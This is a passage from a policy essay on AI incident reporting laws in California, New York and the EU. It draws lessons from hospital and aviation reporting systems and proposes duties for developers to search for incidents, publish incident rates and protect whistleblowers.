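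California and New York have only a weak version of this. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. But each company writes its own framework, so it can commit to very little. Both states also forbid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that had never looked for incidents could honestly state that it knew of none, and a court would have to decide whether that statement was reasonable.

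The fines also matter, though less than this gap. Suppose a company expects an incident report to cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. California's maximum fine for hiding the incident is $1 million, so the company would save money by hiding it even if it were certain to be caught, unless the cover-up itself drove customers away or broke another law. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

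### What hospitals do not report

Hospitals have run incident reporting systems for decades, and the US health department's inspector general has tested how much harm those systems catch. Nurses and doctors first look for harm caused by medical care in the patient records of a random sample of people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The inspector general then asks the hospitals whether they had recorded the same events.

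Reviewers for the US health department's inspector general examined the records of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008, and found that about 27% had suffered harm, half of them only temporarily. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in 2012, compared these events with the hospitals' own reports. Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 14% of the events.

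Hospital managers told the inspector general that staff had not regarded 62% of the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Most of the harm therefore went unreported because staff saw it but did not think it needed reporting, perhaps taking it for an ordinary side effect of treatment. Fear of punishment may explain some of the missing reports, but clearer definitions of what to report would probably have recovered more of them than stronger protection for staff who file them.

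The inspector general repeated the exercise with 770 patients from October 2018. A quarter had suffered harm, and reviewers judged 43% of the harmful events preventable. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reported that the hospitals had missed about half of the harm. Staff again often did not consider the events to be harm, or said that recording them was not normal practice. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and made changes after even fewer.

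The increase from 14% to half does not prove that hospitals improved that much, because the studies used different samples and may have counted different things as capturing an event. Given these results, though, AI companies are unlikely to report most harm in their first few years. An AI developer seldom learns what happened after a chat, whereas a nurse can see that a patient has fallen out of bed.

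AI companies could miss less harm than hospitals do if they decided to look. A developer can search millions of stored conversations overnight, whereas a hospital cannot search every ward for falls.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has been far more successful at getting people to report incidents. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

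The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses to it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database.

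Reporting also protects pilots from penalties. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that the pilot reported it within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has not been found in violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The ten days run from the violation, or from when the pilot knew or should have known about it. A pilot who avoids finding out about a violation therefore risks losing the protection, whereas California's law creates the opposite incentive.

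The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but NASA warns users that they cannot infer from them how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are valuable for their detail. If a dozen pilots describe the same confusing runway sign, that is reason enough to replace it. For error rates, aviation has other sources, such as flight recorders, radar and a good count of flights.

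AI developers get much weaker protection than pilots do. According to act legal, the European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California has no equivalent of the pilots' immunity. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and may pass them to other state agencies, and only the attorney general can seek fines under the law.

Developers have also just seen that a public incident can lead to a lawsuit. California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack and sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Even if the lawsuit is fully justified, a rival's lawyers might conclude that the company should put as little as possible in writing about near misses.

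Full immunity for companies would go too far. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually on the plane and had every reason to avoid a crash, but a company may have made money from the risk it took, and the people it hurt need to be able to sue. It would be better for regulators to promise only that they won't fine a company for a near miss that it reported promptly and didn't cause recklessly, while leaving victims' claims untouched.

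### No figures yet

People outside the governments concerned cannot yet tell how well the AI laws work. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. The European Commission does not seem to have published how many reports it has received under Article 55.

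If California's first figure is low, it will be no more reassuring than HMRC's low number of complaints. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers missed serious incidents, or that the thresholds are so high that almost nothing qualifies. The Hugging Face decision means that the high thresholds would be at least part of the explanation.

The summary may also lack detail, because the state must anonymise the information and leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger cybersecurity or public safety. Only a handful of companies train models above the threshold, so almost any detail could identify one of them. The original reports are exempt from public records requests. Legislators can see them, but according to CalMatters (2025), even those copies may omit what companies describe as trade secrets.

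### A duty to search

The most useful change would be to require developers to look for incidents, as the EU does, and to report how they looked. A developer could state how many conversations it had searched, what it had searched for, and how many hidden test cases the search had found. If the search found 30 of 40 fake incidents, a regulator could assume that it had probably missed about a quarter of the real ones, as long as the fakes resembled them. A company that searched thoroughly and reported ten incidents would then look better than one that reported none without searching.

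Requiring companies to search for incidents would cost them money, and searching private conversations would intrude on users' privacy, as any sampling of those conversations would. The expense is a weak objection for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, many of which already scan conversations for misuse. The privacy objection is stronger. A duty to search for break-ins by AI agents would mostly involve the agents' own records, so it is easier to justify than a duty to search users' conversations for signs of a mental health crisis.

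Someone would also have to check the searches. According to the Governor of California, the state has recently passed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems and a register of AI auditors. The laws were not written for this purpose, but an auditor could plant the test cases without telling the developer what to look for.

### Denominators

Regulators could also ask for the figures that turn a count into a rate, such as the number of users, the number of conversations and the hours agents spent working unsupervised. The best one depends on the harm. Break-ins by agents are best measured per million hours of agents' work, and harmful medical advice per million conversations about health.

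Developers may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive. A regulator could keep the exact figures confidential and publish only incident rates, or give usage in broad bands. It would still have to publish how thoroughly each company had searched for incidents, because a low rate from a poor search would mislead people more than no rate.

Error rates are most useful for small harms. Regulators don't want a separate report for every wrongful account ban, but they could ask each company for a quarterly error rate based on a random sample. Robodebt's critics kept asking how often the system was wrong, and a rate like this would answer that question.

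### Protection for staff and users

Even if a company does not want to know about a problem, some of its employees may. California forbids developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger. But the protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on another team who discovered a dangerous failure would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report that an employer has broken a law.

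Colleen Taylor would have had much the same trouble in Robodebt. Her job was to investigate individual cases, not to assess the scheme's risks, and she noticed the problem because she did that work every day. A law that protects only risk specialists leaves out many of the people likely to see a failure first.

Outside evaluators are worse off. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not shield organisations that test models from retaliation for making a report. A developer could respond to a report by ending their access to its models. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

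California also lets members of the public report incidents confidentially through a website, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the state only has to review reports from developers and may ignore those from the public. The form must also include the reasons an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which a user is unlikely to know. Users would be a better source of information about smaller harms, and more of them would report these if they could simply describe what happened on a short form. Someone would have to sort the reports, though, because many would be mistaken or malicious.

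### Too many reports, and too much detail

Lower reporting thresholds can make each report less useful. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and they send millions of reports a year in the United States alone because the penalties for missing one are severe. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts used a mathematical model to show that if the fine for failing to report is high enough, banks report almost everything and investigators learn little from any one report. Raising California's fines without improving its definitions could have the same effect.

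A regulator can limit the number of reports it receives by setting different reporting rules for different harms. Developers could report each death, break-in and loss of control within days, briefly describe near misses every month, and give sampled rates for wrongful bans and other small harms every quarter. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect early choices, including how to sort incoming information about incidents, to shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also think the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

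The case for confidentiality is strongest straight after an incident. A report on a break-in may describe a weakness that other attackers could use, and a company that fears instant publicity may write as little as possible. Both reasons fade with time. Once the weakness has been repaired, publishing an account without the sensitive details would help other developers avoid the same mistake, as pilots' reports help other pilots.

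California could delay publication by about six months and let an official, rather than the company, decide what to leave out. If reports never become public, researchers cannot compare them with other evidence, such as court cases or hospital records, to find out how much harm the reports miss. The inspector general had both the patients' records and the hospitals' reports, and so could show that hospitals had reported only 14% of the harm.
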